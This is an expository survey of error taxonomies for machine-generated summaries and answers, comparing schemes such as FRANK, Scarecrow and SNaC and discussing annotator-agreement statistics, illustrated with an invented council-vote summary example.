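# Error taxonomies for generated text, ordered by how verifiable each type of flaw is

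## What makes a flaw in a text checkable

An error taxonomy for generated text lists and defines the ways a machine-written passage can go wrong. Researchers apply these taxonomies mainly to two tasks. In summarization, a language model must shorten a document while keeping what matters. In long-form question answering, the model answers a question in a paragraph or more, with or without supplied documents. The document or data that a text should rest on is called its source. Neither task has an answer key, because many different summaries of one article can be good. An annotator, either a person or another model, therefore has to read the text and mark its errors.

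The simplest annotation is a score, such as 3 out of 5, but a developer can't learn from it what to repair, only that something is wrong. In *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021) planned to compile a general taxonomy of errors from the literature on text generation, but had to drop the plan because so few papers described their systems' mistakes. Of 71 papers that presented a text-generating system at three conferences between 2010 and 2020, five contained an error analysis. They define text errors as "countable instances of things that went wrong", which can be judged against the input data, an outside source of knowledge or the purpose of the text. They also advise annotators to describe what is in the text, not how it got there. Calling an error a "hallucination", for instance, is a guess about the system, because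 a reader who finds a wrong number in a match report cannot tell whether the system made it up or copied it from bad data.

A taxonomy can also serve as a checklist. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, examined 68 questions and answers about scientific papers and sorted the mistakes into 20 patterns under seven headings. They then watched ten other scientists assess answers about their own papers. The scientists noticed wrong and incomplete answers unaided, and with the list they seemed to catch subtle fabrications and citation errors they had missed before. The group was small and the observation is qualitative, but it suggests that readers miss errors because nothing reminds them to look.

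When two annotators disagree about whether a sentence is wrong, they need something to check it against, because naming the supposed mistake doesn't settle the disagreement. What they can check it against differs a great deal from one kind of flaw to another.

### The Mill Street library

An invented example will help to keep the kinds apart. The source is a short news item:

> The council voted 7 to 4 to close the Mill Street library. Councillor Adams, who voted against, said visits had fallen from 40,000 to 22,000 because opening hours had been cut. The building will be sold once asbestos is removed.

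A model returns this summary:

> The council voted 8 to 3 to close the Mill Street library. Only four councillors backed closure. Opening hours were cut because visits fell, and visits nearly halved. Asbestos is banned in every country. It was a heartbreaking day for readers.

An annotator might list seven flaws. The numbers follow the order of the summary and carry no ranking.

1. The vote is 8 to 3 in the summary and 7 to 4 in the source.
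2. Four councillors backed closure, according to the summary's second sentence. The source has seven, and the summary's own first sentence has eight.
3. Falling visits have become the cause of the shorter hours. In the source, Adams blames the shorter hours for the falling visits.
4. "Nearly halved" stands in for a drop from 40,000 to 22,000.
5. The claim that every country bans asbestos has no counterpart in the source.
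6. Nothing in the source describes the day as heartbreaking.
7. The planned sale of the building is missing.

Listing the flaws requires some decisions. The vote contains two wrong numbers but counts here as one flaw, since one correction repairs it. Flaw 2 is harder to classify because an editor could change "four" to "seven", which makes it a wrong number, or "backed" to "opposed", which makes it a wrong word. Either edit would make the sentence match the source. Van Miltenburg and colleagues call this error ambiguity. Because of it, two annotators can agree that a sentence is wrong but categorize the error differently. One remedy the researchers describe is a fixed order of preference among the categories. Flaw 4 is only a candidate, because visits fell by 45 percent and some readers will consider "nearly halved" fair.

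### Four conditions

Adjudication means deciding whether a reported flaw really is one. A decisive check is a way of adjudicating that competent people accept in advance and whose result ends the dispute. It needs an agreed standard, accessible evidence, a procedure, and independent checkers who reach the same result.

The vote count meets all of these conditions. Everyone accepts that a summary should not report a different vote from the article it summarizes, so there is a standard. The article is available, so there is evidence. The procedure is to find the sentence about the vote and compare the figures, and people who do this independently will all find that the vote was 7 to 4.

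If any one of these is missing, the dispute can go on. A claim about what councillors said in a closed meeting is either true or false, but a checker with no record of the meeting cannot find out which. Standards also often depend on convention. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied short promotional blurbs that a model wrote from hotel descriptions and reviews. The blurbs contained phrases such as "a local gem" that the descriptions did not support, but the task's rules allowed them because the blurbs were meant to flatter. A news desk would presumably cut the same phrases.

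*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a paper on training models, uses a stricter definition. It grades texts against a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria. A criterion is verifiable if a program can extract the relevant content and match it deterministically against a known target, and fuzzy if the grader still has to understand language. By that definition, comparing two vote counts in free prose could easily count as fuzzy because the grader has to read the prose, even though no sensible person would dispute the result.

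If a flaw counted as checkable only when a program could detect it, very few flaws would qualify. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) broke the rubrics for three existing test sets (news summaries, medical conversations and chat about supplied facts) into 75 small criteria. It then had an editor model assign to simple code any criteria that code could check, and the model assigned none. But the available code was crude. It could detect repeated phrases, cut-off endings and formatting debris, and measure word overlap with the source. A better library of checkers might have handled some of the 75.

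Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make it easy to train an AI system on a task: objective truth, fast checking, checking at scale, low noise and a graded reward. Objective truth, which Wei defines as everyone agreeing on what good solutions are, is close to the agreed standard above. Speed, scale and grading matter for training, but a check can be decisive without them. Wei's example of a slow check is an essay whose statements may take longer to verify than the essay took to write, though each verification might still be decisive.

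### Measuring agreement

Whether independent checkers reach the same result is an empirical question, and the obvious way to measure it overstates their agreement. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 sentences. Each marks 10 as wrong, including 6 that both mark.

| | B marks it wrong | B leaves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| A leaves it | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

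They gave the same verdict on 6 + 86 = 92 sentences, a raw agreement of 0.92. Most of that comes from sentences that neither had any reason to mark. Two people who each marked 10 sentences at random would both mark a given sentence with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both leave it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they would agree 0.82 of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the annotators covered:

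kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. If raw agreement stays the same, kappa falls as flaws get rarer.

Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance, as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with more than two annotators, with missing labels, and with ordered scales on which a near miss should count for less than a wide one. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, treats alpha and kappa as equivalent when there are two annotators, unordered labels and no gaps. They are very nearly equivalent in that case, but alpha pools both annotators' labels before calculating expected disagreement, and corrects for sample size. Here the pool holds 200 labels,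 20 of them "wrong", and two labels drawn from it differ with probability 0.181. Alpha is then 1 − 0.08/0.181, or 0.558, compared with 0.556 for kappa.

Conventional labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" describe how good a score is, but James notes that researchers do not all accept the same thresholds. Van Miltenburg and colleagues mention an alpha of 0.8 as an example of the score that guidelines might have to reach before the real annotation starts, and annotators A and B would not reach it.

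Many studies ask annotators to underline the faulty words, and each underlined stretch is called a span. Researchers usually compare spans with F1, which treats one annotator's marks as the reference and combines the share of the other's marks that match (precision) with the share of the reference that the other found (recall). For annotators A and B, precision and recall are both 6 out of 10, so F1 is 0.6. F1 does not correct for chance agreement. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the spans marked by different human annotators overlapped with an F1 of at most 0.51, so the agreement between A and B is fairly high for the field.

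High agreement does not establish that a scheme is valid. James distinguishes reliability, meaning that annotators apply a scheme consistently, from validity, meaning that the scheme measures what it should. Han and Kim found a case in which reliability improved without a detectable gain in validity. They had five models from three companies grade texts, identified the rubric clauses on which the models disagreed most, and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, clarify those clauses. On news summaries, alpha among the five judges rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. The difference in rank correlation was −0.007, with a confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021. This suggests that the judges came to interpret the rubric more alike, but not more as the experts did. On the medical and chat data, neither kind of agreement improved by the margin Han and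 Kim had fixed beforehand. Matching verdicts therefore satisfy only one of the four conditions, and only if the checkers are independent. Models with similar training may share blind spots.

### Noticing a flaw and ruling on it

Detection means noticing a flaw without being told where it is. Readers can miss a flaw that would be easy to adjudicate once pointed out, and most published agreement figures mix detection with adjudication.

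*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) measured separately how many errors annotators find and how often their marks are upheld. It used chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, cut into short sections. First-pass annotators (medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers) marked sections that contained an error, and the model GPT-5 separately proposed errors. Sections that drew conflicting judgments, along with a few others, were then ruled on by both medical experts and fact-checkers, all recruited through the online platform Prolific. Judged by these rulings, a single first-pass annotator found about a fifth of the errors, but most of what the annotators marked was upheld, 87 percent by the medical experts and 75 percent by the fact-checkers. GPT-5 found 71 percent of the errors by the experts' rulings and 80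 percent by the fact-checkers', though these figures favour it because its proposals helped determine which sections got a ruling. Errors that nobody flagged are missing from all these figures, so the true detection rates are probably lower.

The consequences for measurement can be severe. When Cecil and Freedman scored GPT-5 against only the sections on which all first-pass annotators had agreed, its precision was 2 percent. Anyone with only that reference would have rejected the detector for raising false alarms, but adjudicators later confirmed that most of those alarms were real errors in the text.

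People overlook even flaws they can recognize. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in machine translations and later revise their own marks on the same texts. The translators kept more than four fifths of their marks and deleted about a tenth. They also marked new errors, equal to 30 percent of the original number for Chinese to English and 41 percent for English to German.

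Annotators A and B marked eight sentences differently, which is why their kappa was 0.56 rather than 1. The table does not show whether they disagreed about those sentences or whether one of them had overlooked each one. Kappa would rise to 1 if each annotator accepted the other's four extra marks on seeing them, but would stay at 0.56 if both kept their original judgments. A low score from a single pass is therefore poor evidence that a type of flaw is hard to settle.

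Annotators also mark correct text as wrong. Schmidtová and colleagues paid crowd workers to underline errors in the hotel blurbs, and in-house experts who reviewed 60 of the underlined spans found no error in 32. The researchers suspect that workers marked a fact as unsupported when they could not quickly find it in a long description, even though the evidence was there and the standard was clear.

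Marking something as an error can bias adjudicators towards judging it to be one. Riley and colleagues planted false errors by labelling one or two random words as a major mistake. Translators kept an average of 13 percent of these labels for Chinese to English and 25 percent for English to German, and one translator kept 79 percent. Cecil and Freedman saw medical experts change their verdict to "error" after reading a comment, which might reflect good reasoning or undue influence. In the same study, two medical experts who judged the same section agreed 81 percent of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67 percent of the time. Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.05 among the medical experts, partly because nearly every section they saw was faulty, which made chance agreement likely.

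### How much a flaw matters

Severity is a separate matter. The translators in the study by Riley and colleagues chose a category for each span, such as grammar or mistranslation, and then separately marked the error as major or minor. Schmidtová and colleagues graded severity by how a hotel guest might react. Of the 28 spans that contained an error, 13 were unlikely to draw a complaint, 13 might draw one, and 2 might damage the company's reputation or lead to a claim for compensation.

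A flaw can be trivial and still beyond dispute. The library closes whether the vote was 7 to 4 or 8 to 3, so the wrong count doesn't matter to most readers, but it matters a lot to a campaigner working out how many councillors to win over. Leaving out the sale would matter more to somebody who lives next door. The severity of a flaw depends on who is reading and why, even though the vote count is wrong for every reader.

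In practice, noticing a flaw and judging it to be an error are hard to separate. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, human annotators agree less on minor errors than on major ones, and in nearly perfect translations they often differ over whether a slight imperfection is an error at all. An annotator who leaves an imperfection unmarked may have seen it and decided it didn't matter, but this doesn't explain most misses. Every section that Cecil and Freedman sent to adjudication had been missed or judged sound by at least one reader, and the medical experts called the error major in 35 percent of their first judgments.

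### Three groups

Flaws fall into three groups according to how a dispute about them can end. Some can be settled by a decisive check. Others require expert judgment, and experts largely agree about them, though no procedure determines the answer. The rest are contested, meaning that informed people still disagree after seeing the same evidence and arguments.

The last clause of that definition matters most because raw disagreement overstates how much is contested. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave four annotators 500 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The annotators wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons anonymously, including their own. Agreement on the original labels, measured by alpha, was 0.35. It rose to 0.50 after the researchers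 removed labels when annotators no longer accepted their own reasons for them, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels with a reason that most of the other annotators accepted. Some of the final rise was inevitable, because removing unpopular labels raises agreement. The rise to 0.50 is harder to dismiss because it came from annotators rejecting their own reasons. After peer review, the pairs still had 1.28 acceptable labels on average, though the sample was chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about it.

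Medicine shows how untidy the middle group is. HealthBench is a test set in which physicians decide whether a chatbot's answer meets a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of those decisions and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. Uncertainty in medicine itself did not change the odds of disagreement, but missing context or an ambiguous question multiplied them by about 2.5. These look like failures of accessible evidence that a better-written case could fix, but they account for only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest varied from case to case, and specialty, wording and the physician's identity did not explain it. Experts agree often enough for their judgment to be useful, but an outsider cannot easily predict when they will disagree.

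Clearer rules can make a flaw easier to check. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports two rounds of human ratings of product summaries, in which agreement between raters (alpha) rose from 0.70 to 0.86. Agreement was among the highest on faithfulness, meaning that the source supports every claim, because raters could look the claims up in the product data. Agreement on coherence, or how well the sentences fit together, started lower. Agreement on relevance improved once raters had detailed guidelines on what to treat as important. The guidelines replaced the raters' individual standards with a shared one, so a judgment that departed from it could be treated as an error for the purposes of the study.

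Other researchers largely avoid the problem through their choice of material. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) uses 900 expert-labelled answers from two 2023 models, on tasks designed so that people could assess the mistakes objectively. This yields clean labels for testing detectors, but good results on them don't show how a detector handles flaws that people can't assess objectively.

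## How the main taxonomies sort errors

Most published taxonomies do not sort errors by how verifiable they are. In *A Survey of Error Annotation Schemes for Human and Machine Generated Text*, Huidrom and Belz (2022) compared 22 schemes, half designed for machine-written text and half for human writing such as learners' essays. The smallest had 4 categories and the largest 39, counting the top node. They found little agreement on how many kinds of error to distinguish, or how finely. A common division, familiar from machine translation, is between accuracy errors, which distort the content of the original, and fluency errors, which concern grammar and style.

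The principle behind a list is more informative than its length, because it determines what an annotator has to look at.

### Parts of a sentence

In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) based their error categories on linguistic structure. FRANK is their collection of 2,250 machine-written news summaries, in which annotators marked errors sentence by sentence. The three researchers treat the news article as the truth, so what they call factuality is faithfulness to the article, and a summary that accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake counts as factual.

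One taxonomy starts from frame semantics, a theory in which a sentence describes an event or state through a predicate (what happened), core participants (who or what was involved) and circumstances (when, where or how). Any of these can be wrong, and so can the links between sentences. In its worked example, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019.

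| FRANK category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The event or relation | The FDA rejected the vaccine |
| Entity | A main participant or its attributes | The FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | The approval came in 2014 |
| Coreference | A pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing, or to nothing clear | "They say", with nobody for "they" to refer to |
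| Discourse link | The order in time or the cause that connects two statements | Clinical trials come before the DNA sequencing |
| Out of article | The article does not contain the information | China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine |
| Grammatical | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" |

Bad grammar appears on a list of factual errors because nobody can check a meaningless sentence against an article. Minor slips pass.

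Only about 1 percent of the errors fell outside the seven categories, which Pagnoni and colleagues take as evidence that the typology is complete. It is complete only for errors their annotators could mark, and because they judged one sentence at a time, they could not mark a fact missing from the whole summary. Nearly half of the summaries were single sentences and had no coreference or link errors, so comparing error counts between short and long summaries is risky.

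Annotators agreed more on whether a sentence was wrong than on the category of error, probably partly because the categories overlap. For example, if a summary credits the FDA with approving a malaria vaccine that the article never mentions, the error fits both the wrong-participant and out-of-article categories.

*Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization* (Zhu, Qi and Lau, 2023) removes this overlap by using two labels. The first classifies the faulty part as entity, predicate, circumstance, coreference, link or other. For entity, predicate and circumstance errors, the second records whether the wrong words occur in the source (intrinsic) or not (extrinsic). In the paper's example, a summary says Lucas is waiting at the train station, but in the original chat he is at the airport. This is a circumstance error, and it is extrinsic because the chat doesn't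 mention a train station.

Annotators still found it hard to choose the faulty part. Six pairs reached kappas between 0.39 and 0.59 on whether a sentence contained an error, and only 0.25 to 0.44 on its class. Each pair then discussed its disagreements with one of the scheme's designers, and they settled all but 0.3 percent of the sentences. This was hardly an independent check, but the near-complete agreement suggests that few of the original disagreements were about contested flaws.

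### Where the wrong words come from

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) compares automatic error detectors across nine existing data sets. Several of these had their own error categories, which Tang and colleagues merged into a grid with four cells. The grid sorts errors by whether the summary misuses words from the source (intrinsic) or brings in words from elsewhere (extrinsic), and by whether the error is in a noun phrase or a predicate. If annotators had marked an entire sentence, Tang and colleagues labelled it an intrinsic or extrinsic sentence error. They dropped discourse errors, which were uncommon and missing from most of the data sets.

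Many papers use "extrinsic" for an unsupported addition, meaning a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The grid shows why an extrinsic error can also contradict the source. In the Mill Street summary, the vote of 8 to 3 contradicts the source, but neither number occurs there as a vote count, so the error is extrinsic. The claim that only four councillors backed closure also contradicts the source, but it is intrinsic because the number occurs there as the count of votes against. An annotator would check both claims against the same half-sentence of the news item, so the origin of the words doesn't affect how to check a claim, though it may help a developer guess what went wrong inside the model.

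The merger also showed that earlier researchers had mostly meant different things by their categories. Tang and colleagues assigned FRANK's entity errors to the extrinsic noun phrase cell, then found that some were intrinsic. Out-of-article errors could belong to either a noun phrase or a predicate. When they checked samples from three of the data sets by hand, more than 90 percent of their assignments seemed right, but the assignments for FRANK fitted worst.

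FRANK and another data set, XSumFaith, cover the same summaries of one news collection, yet the proportions of error types look very different in the two. Part of the gap comes from the conversion, and part comes from disagreement about whether a summary contains an error at all. Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that one data set labelled consistent with the article and another labelled inconsistent, and 98 of these disagreements were between FRANK and XSumFaith. They corrected the labels using their own judgment. A finding that a model makes "mostly extrinsic errors" can therefore depend on which data set's annotators counted them.

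### The edit that would repair the text

A developer might care less about grammar than about what to change. Huidrom and Belz (2023), in *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, collected the content categories from 15 schemes, ten of them for machine translation, and looked for common ground. They found almost complete agreement at the top level and much less below it. The three top categories correspond to three edits:

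- Omission: the text lacks something from the input that it should convey. Adding words repairs it.
- Addition: the text contains something that is not in the input and should not be there. Deleting words repairs it.
- Substitution: the text tries to convey something from the input and gets it wrong. Replacing words repairs it.

Annotators can label any of these errors separately for severity, the number of words involved and the kind of content affected (a name, a number, a negation), so the hierarchy doesn't need a "wrong number" branch under every heading.

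Some errors that could fit two fine categories fit only one coarse category. For example, changing either the number or the verb might correct the error in "Only four councillors backed closure". In FRANK, it is an entity error if the number is changed and a predicate error if the verb is. Both edits are replacements, so a taxonomy that sorts errors by type of edit would class it as a substitution either way.

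The definitions are also hard to apply because they depend on what a passage is intended to convey. In the Mill Street summary, one annotator could record the asbestos claim as an addition and the missing sale as an omission. Another could notice that the source mentions asbestos and the sale in a single sentence, read the summary's asbestos sentence as a garbled version of it, and record one substitution instead. Two careful people with the same texts could therefore count the errors differently, though they would agree that the summary needs repair.

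The same top-level label can also have different meanings in different schemes. In PolyTope, one of the 15 schemes, "addition" means unnecessary material copied from the source, whereas most of the others use it for material that the source does not contain. Huidrom and Belz list both under addition. An annotator can recognize invented material by searching the source, but whether copied material was necessary depends on what the summary was for. Tang and colleagues, who also used PolyTope, treated its additions as factually consistent because they come from the source.

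Huidrom and Belz restrict their taxonomy to tasks in which the input largely determines the content, such as translation or summarization. Even among these tasks, omission works differently in a summary, which is supposed to leave most things out. They think it is much less clear what counts as an error when a system writes freely from a short prompt. They had not yet tested the taxonomy with annotators.

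### What ordinary readers notice

*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) presents Scarecrow, a scheme for classifying errors in text written from a prompt. Annotators read one human-written sentence from a news article, followed by a paragraph that continued it, written either by one of four language models, all long obsolete, or by the original journalist. They had no source text to check the paragraph against.

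Dou and colleagues needed categories that people could apply after an hour or two of training. They drafted a list from linguistic analysis and errors they had observed in machine text, then revised it over several pilot rounds in which 30 crowd workers annotated 60 paragraphs. The final list has ten categories in three groups.

| Group | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Language errors | Grammar and usage | Missing, extra, wrong or misplaced words |
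| | Off-prompt | Unrelated to the prompt, or contradicts it |
| | Redundant | Repeats words or ideas |
| | Self-contradiction | Contradicts an earlier part of the paragraph |
| | Incoherent | Confusing, though no other language category fits |
| Factual errors | Bad math | Wrong arithmetic or conversion of units or currency |
| | Encyclopedic | A fact that the annotator knows to be wrong |
| | Commonsense | Violates a basic understanding of the world |
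| Reader issues | Needs Google | The reader would have to search to verify it |
| | Technical jargon | The reader would need expertise to understand it |

"Factual" here means accurate about the world, whereas in FRANK it means accurate to the source article, so the factual error rates in two papers can measure different things.

The group called reader issues is unusual because Dou and colleagues do not consider its members to be errors. They told annotators not to look anything up, so "Needs Google" marks a claim that somebody ought to check. Whether a claim gets this label or is marked as an encyclopedic error depends on what the reader knows. A building surveyor who knows that some countries still permit asbestos would label the Mill Street sentence an encyclopedic error, while a reader who merely had doubts would label it "Needs Google". Human-written paragraphs received the most "Needs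 Google" marks, presumably because real journalism is full of names and figures, so counting those marks as flaws would penalize writers for being specific.

The reported agreement among Scarecrow's annotators depends on whether it is corrected for chance. Ten people annotated each paragraph, and Dou and colleagues report alphas between 0.71 and 0.99 for the error categories, computed word by word. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) point out in *SNAC*, a study of coherence in long summaries, that these figures are observed agreement without the correction. When they recalculated alpha with the correction for three randomly chosen annotators, the average was 0.14 over all categories and 0.05 over the five worst.

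The gap is so large because rare categories inflate uncorrected agreement, and about 99 percent of words carry no bad math label. Dou and colleagues warn about this and also report the share of marked words that at least two of the ten annotators marked, which was 12 percent for encyclopedic errors.

These numbers still don't separate noticing a flaw from judging it, but the same paper's comparison of one annotator's marks with those of the other nine helps a little. When one person labelled words as bad math, at least one of the others had given them the same label 72 percent of the time, although a single annotator found only 14 percent of what the nine had marked between them. Arithmetic slips seem easy to miss but fairly easy to recognize once noticed. For encyclopedic errors, at least one other annotator had given the same label only 22 percent of the time, and for commonsense errors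 17 percent. These two labels depend heavily on the annotator, perhaps because the other nine lacked the knowledge, or because they noticed the same words and chose "Needs Google".

### Lists for particular kinds of text

SummEval, a widely used collection of rated news summaries, uses scores instead of error categories. Five crowd workers and three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions: consistency (agreement with the article), relevance (selection of important content), fluency (quality of individual sentences), and coherence (how well the sentences fit together). Scores don't locate errors, so testing error detectors on this data requires a rule for converting scores to labels. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of automatic consistency checkers on 11 data sets, counts a SummEval summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5 for consistency. 81.6 percent of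 the summaries pass this strict rule.

Goyal and colleagues developed SNaC for 35- or 40-sentence summaries of whole books and films. It defines four coherence errors: a new character without introduction, a missing reference to an event or object, an abrupt scene transition, and inconsistency. It also defines three language errors: repetition, ungrammatical or nonsensical text, and unclear coreference. The list draws on the linguist Tanya Reinhart's three conditions for coherence, which are that a text should be connected, consistent and relevant. Annotators read the summary from the beginning and judge each passage by what came before it, so they don't need the book or film.

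HaluQuestQA, a data set of long answers to questions, uses five categories: question misconception (a false assumption in the question), factuality, relevance, completeness and references (unhelpful examples and links). Only factuality has a close equivalent in FRANK, because FRANK covers summaries, which have to match a document rather than meet a request.

### One flaw in several classes

The table applies four of the schemes to the Mill Street summary. The entries follow the published definitions, but some are debatable. For Scarecrow, the annotator sees only the summary. The table omits "nearly halved", which was only a candidate.

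| Flaw | FRANK | Tang and colleagues | Huidrom and Belz | Scarecrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vote is 8 to 3 | Circumstance | Extrinsic noun phrase | Substitution | Needs Google |
| Only four backed closure | Entity or predicate | Intrinsic noun phrase or extrinsic predicate | Substitution | Self-contradiction |
| Cause and effect change places | Discourse link | Intrinsic predicate | Substitution | None |
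| Every country bans asbestos | Out of article | Extrinsic sentence | Addition or substitution | Encyclopedic or Needs Google |
| A heartbreaking day | Out of article | Extrinsic sentence | Addition | None |
| The sale is missing | None | None | Omission | None |

Only FRANK has a separate category for the reversed cause. Tang and colleagues dropped discourse errors and converted FRANK's link errors, along with its leftover errors, to intrinsic predicate errors. Three of the four schemes don't count the missing sale as an error, so a system that omitted half of every article could score perfectly on them.

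The taxonomies differ more on unclear pronouns. Suppose the summary continued with "She blamed the cuts" without having mentioned Councillor Adams. FRANK classes this as a coreference error, and therefore as a factual one. SNaC classes it as a language error, which doesn't count against coherence. Zhu and colleagues keep coreference as a class but don't label it intrinsic or extrinsic, while Tang and colleagues convert it to an intrinsic noun phrase error.

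The two main decisions reflect different aims. FRANK's annotators must decide whether the article supports the sentence, which they can't do without knowing who "she" is. Goyal and colleagues wanted to know whether readers could follow a story, and they found that unclear pronouns rarely made this harder unless the grammar was also bad. The researchers agree that the pronoun lacks an antecedent but disagree about what this flaw harms.

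True information that the source does not contain is harder to classify, because the schemes disagree on whether it is a flaw. If the summary added that builders once used asbestos widely, FRANK's annotators would have to mark it as out of article. *TRUE* is equally strict and treats any factual claim without support in the source as inconsistent, although it exempts opinions, which might well cover the heartbreaking day. *TRUE* justifies its strictness by arguing that truth about the world is subjective and depends on a person's knowledge, values and beliefs. That seems overstated, since the history of building materials doesn't depend on anybody's values. *TRUE* also gives a better argument, that the task is more clearly defined when everybody compares the text with the same document.

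The strict rule makes no sense for a long answer written without supplied documents. A reader who asked why the council must remove asbestos before selling the building would probably welcome the extra sentence. Some researchers have compromised by letting annotators record that an addition is unsupported without implying that it is false. Of the nine data sets that Tang and colleagues merged, one does this with a label for "factual hallucination" and another with a label for "world knowledge".

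### What the annotator compares the text with

A more useful principle for settling disputes comes from *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods* (Belz, Mille and Howcroft, 2020). The paper classifies quality criteria, the properties that evaluators rate, partly by their frame of reference, meaning whatever evaluators must consult besides the text. Evaluators need only the text to judge grammaticality. They also need the input to judge whether the text preserves the input's meaning, and an external source such as a knowledge base to judge factual accuracy.

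They also separate correctness from goodness. A criterion concerns correctness if we can say when a text meets it as well as possible, for instance when it has no grammatical errors. Fluency is a matter of goodness because even a text with no clumsy phrases might be made to read better. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, define correctness through countable errors. This distinction roughly matches the difference between an error list like FRANK's and the SummEval scores. Annotators can still disagree about countable errors, as Scarecrow's could about which passages were incoherent.

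The 2025 taxonomy defines 111 criteria and adds target outputs as a frame of reference, for evaluations that compare a text with model answers. It sets standard definitions because the names in use are unreliable. Of three papers that reported on "fluency", one gave no real definition, one meant grammaticality, and one meant grammar combined with correct logic. Belz and colleagues therefore classify a criterion by the question evaluators had to answer, not by its name. For example, one study of "naturalness" asked whether a native speaker could have produced the sentence. Evaluators can answer that from the sentence alone, but they would need to know the situation to judge whether the sentence was a natural thing to say.

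Some criteria are hard to classify even this way. In 2020 Belz and colleagues used coherence as an example of a property that involves both form and content, but in 2025 they listed it under content.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to sort the criteria in 3,334 papers on text generation, published between 2020 and 2025, into the taxonomy. Six criteria had to be added because the taxonomy lacked them. Two people checked 155 of the assignments and gave them average marks of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5. These marks are weak evidence that people would sort the criteria alike, because approving a suggested category is easier than choosing one unaided, but they show that the taxonomy covers most of what researchers measure.

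To sort errors, we need to split two of these frames, the input and the external. The input may be a source, which supplies evidence, or a question, which sets a task, and a text can fail one without failing the other. "External" covers both the world, which is the same for everybody, and readers, who differ. A text can therefore be compared with five things: the source, the question, the world, the reader and the text itself.

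Several categories also need splitting. A pronoun with the wrong antecedent misreports the source, but a missing antecedent is visible in the text itself. Readers can catch a wrong sum from the text alone but need outside information to catch a wrong exchange rate. The source shows what a summary omitted, but whether that information belonged there depends on the summary's purpose. Off-prompt covers both straying from the prompt and contradicting it, and a contradiction can be checked by treating the prompt as a source. The text shows whether a new character is introduced, but whether an introduction was necessary depends on the reader. Goyal and colleagues exempt famous people such as Barack Obama.

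| Compared with | Categories |
|---|---|
| The source | FRANK: predicate, entity, circumstance, discourse link, out of article, coreference (wrong antecedent). Tang and colleagues: all intrinsic and extrinsic errors. Huidrom and Belz: addition, substitution, omission (whether the source has the information). Scarecrow: off-prompt (contradicts the prompt). SummEval: consistency. |
| The world | Scarecrow: encyclopedic, commonsense, bad math (conversions). HaluQuestQA: factuality, question misconception. |
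| The text itself | FRANK: grammatical, coreference (no clear antecedent). Scarecrow: grammar and usage, redundant, self-contradiction, incoherent, bad math (sums). SNaC: inconsistency, abrupt scene transition, repetition, ungrammatical or nonsensical text, unclear coreference. SummEval: coherence, fluency. |
| The question or purpose | Huidrom and Belz: omission (whether the information belonged). Scarecrow: off-prompt (unrelated to the prompt). SummEval: relevance. HaluQuestQA: relevance, completeness, references. |
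| The reader | Scarecrow: Needs Google, technical jargon. SNaC: new character without introduction, missing reference to an event or object. |

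## Contradicting the source

A summary contradicts its source when it makes a claim that cannot be true if the source is true. Of all the flaws in generated text, this one comes closest to meeting all four conditions for a decisive check, because anyone who reports it can point to a passage that rules out the claim.

Claims missing from the source differ from contradictions because no passage can show that they are missing. Annotators for *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) had to mark the sentences in a conversation that showed where a summary had distorted it. The instructions warned that there might be no sentence to mark when the summary had added information.

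### The check, step by step

The checker first isolates one claim, since most sentences make several. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had a model split about 10,000 summary sentences into their smallest factual claims and got nearly five per sentence. "The council voted 8 to 3 to close the Mill Street library" makes at least three: that the council voted, that the vote was to close this library, and that the count was 8 to 3. In *Where did you get that?* (2025), annotators compared one summary sentence with one source sentence and judged separately whether the source supported it and whether the source refuted it. They could answer "support" if the source backed only part of the summary sentence, so the Mill Street sentence would be marked as both supported and refuted.

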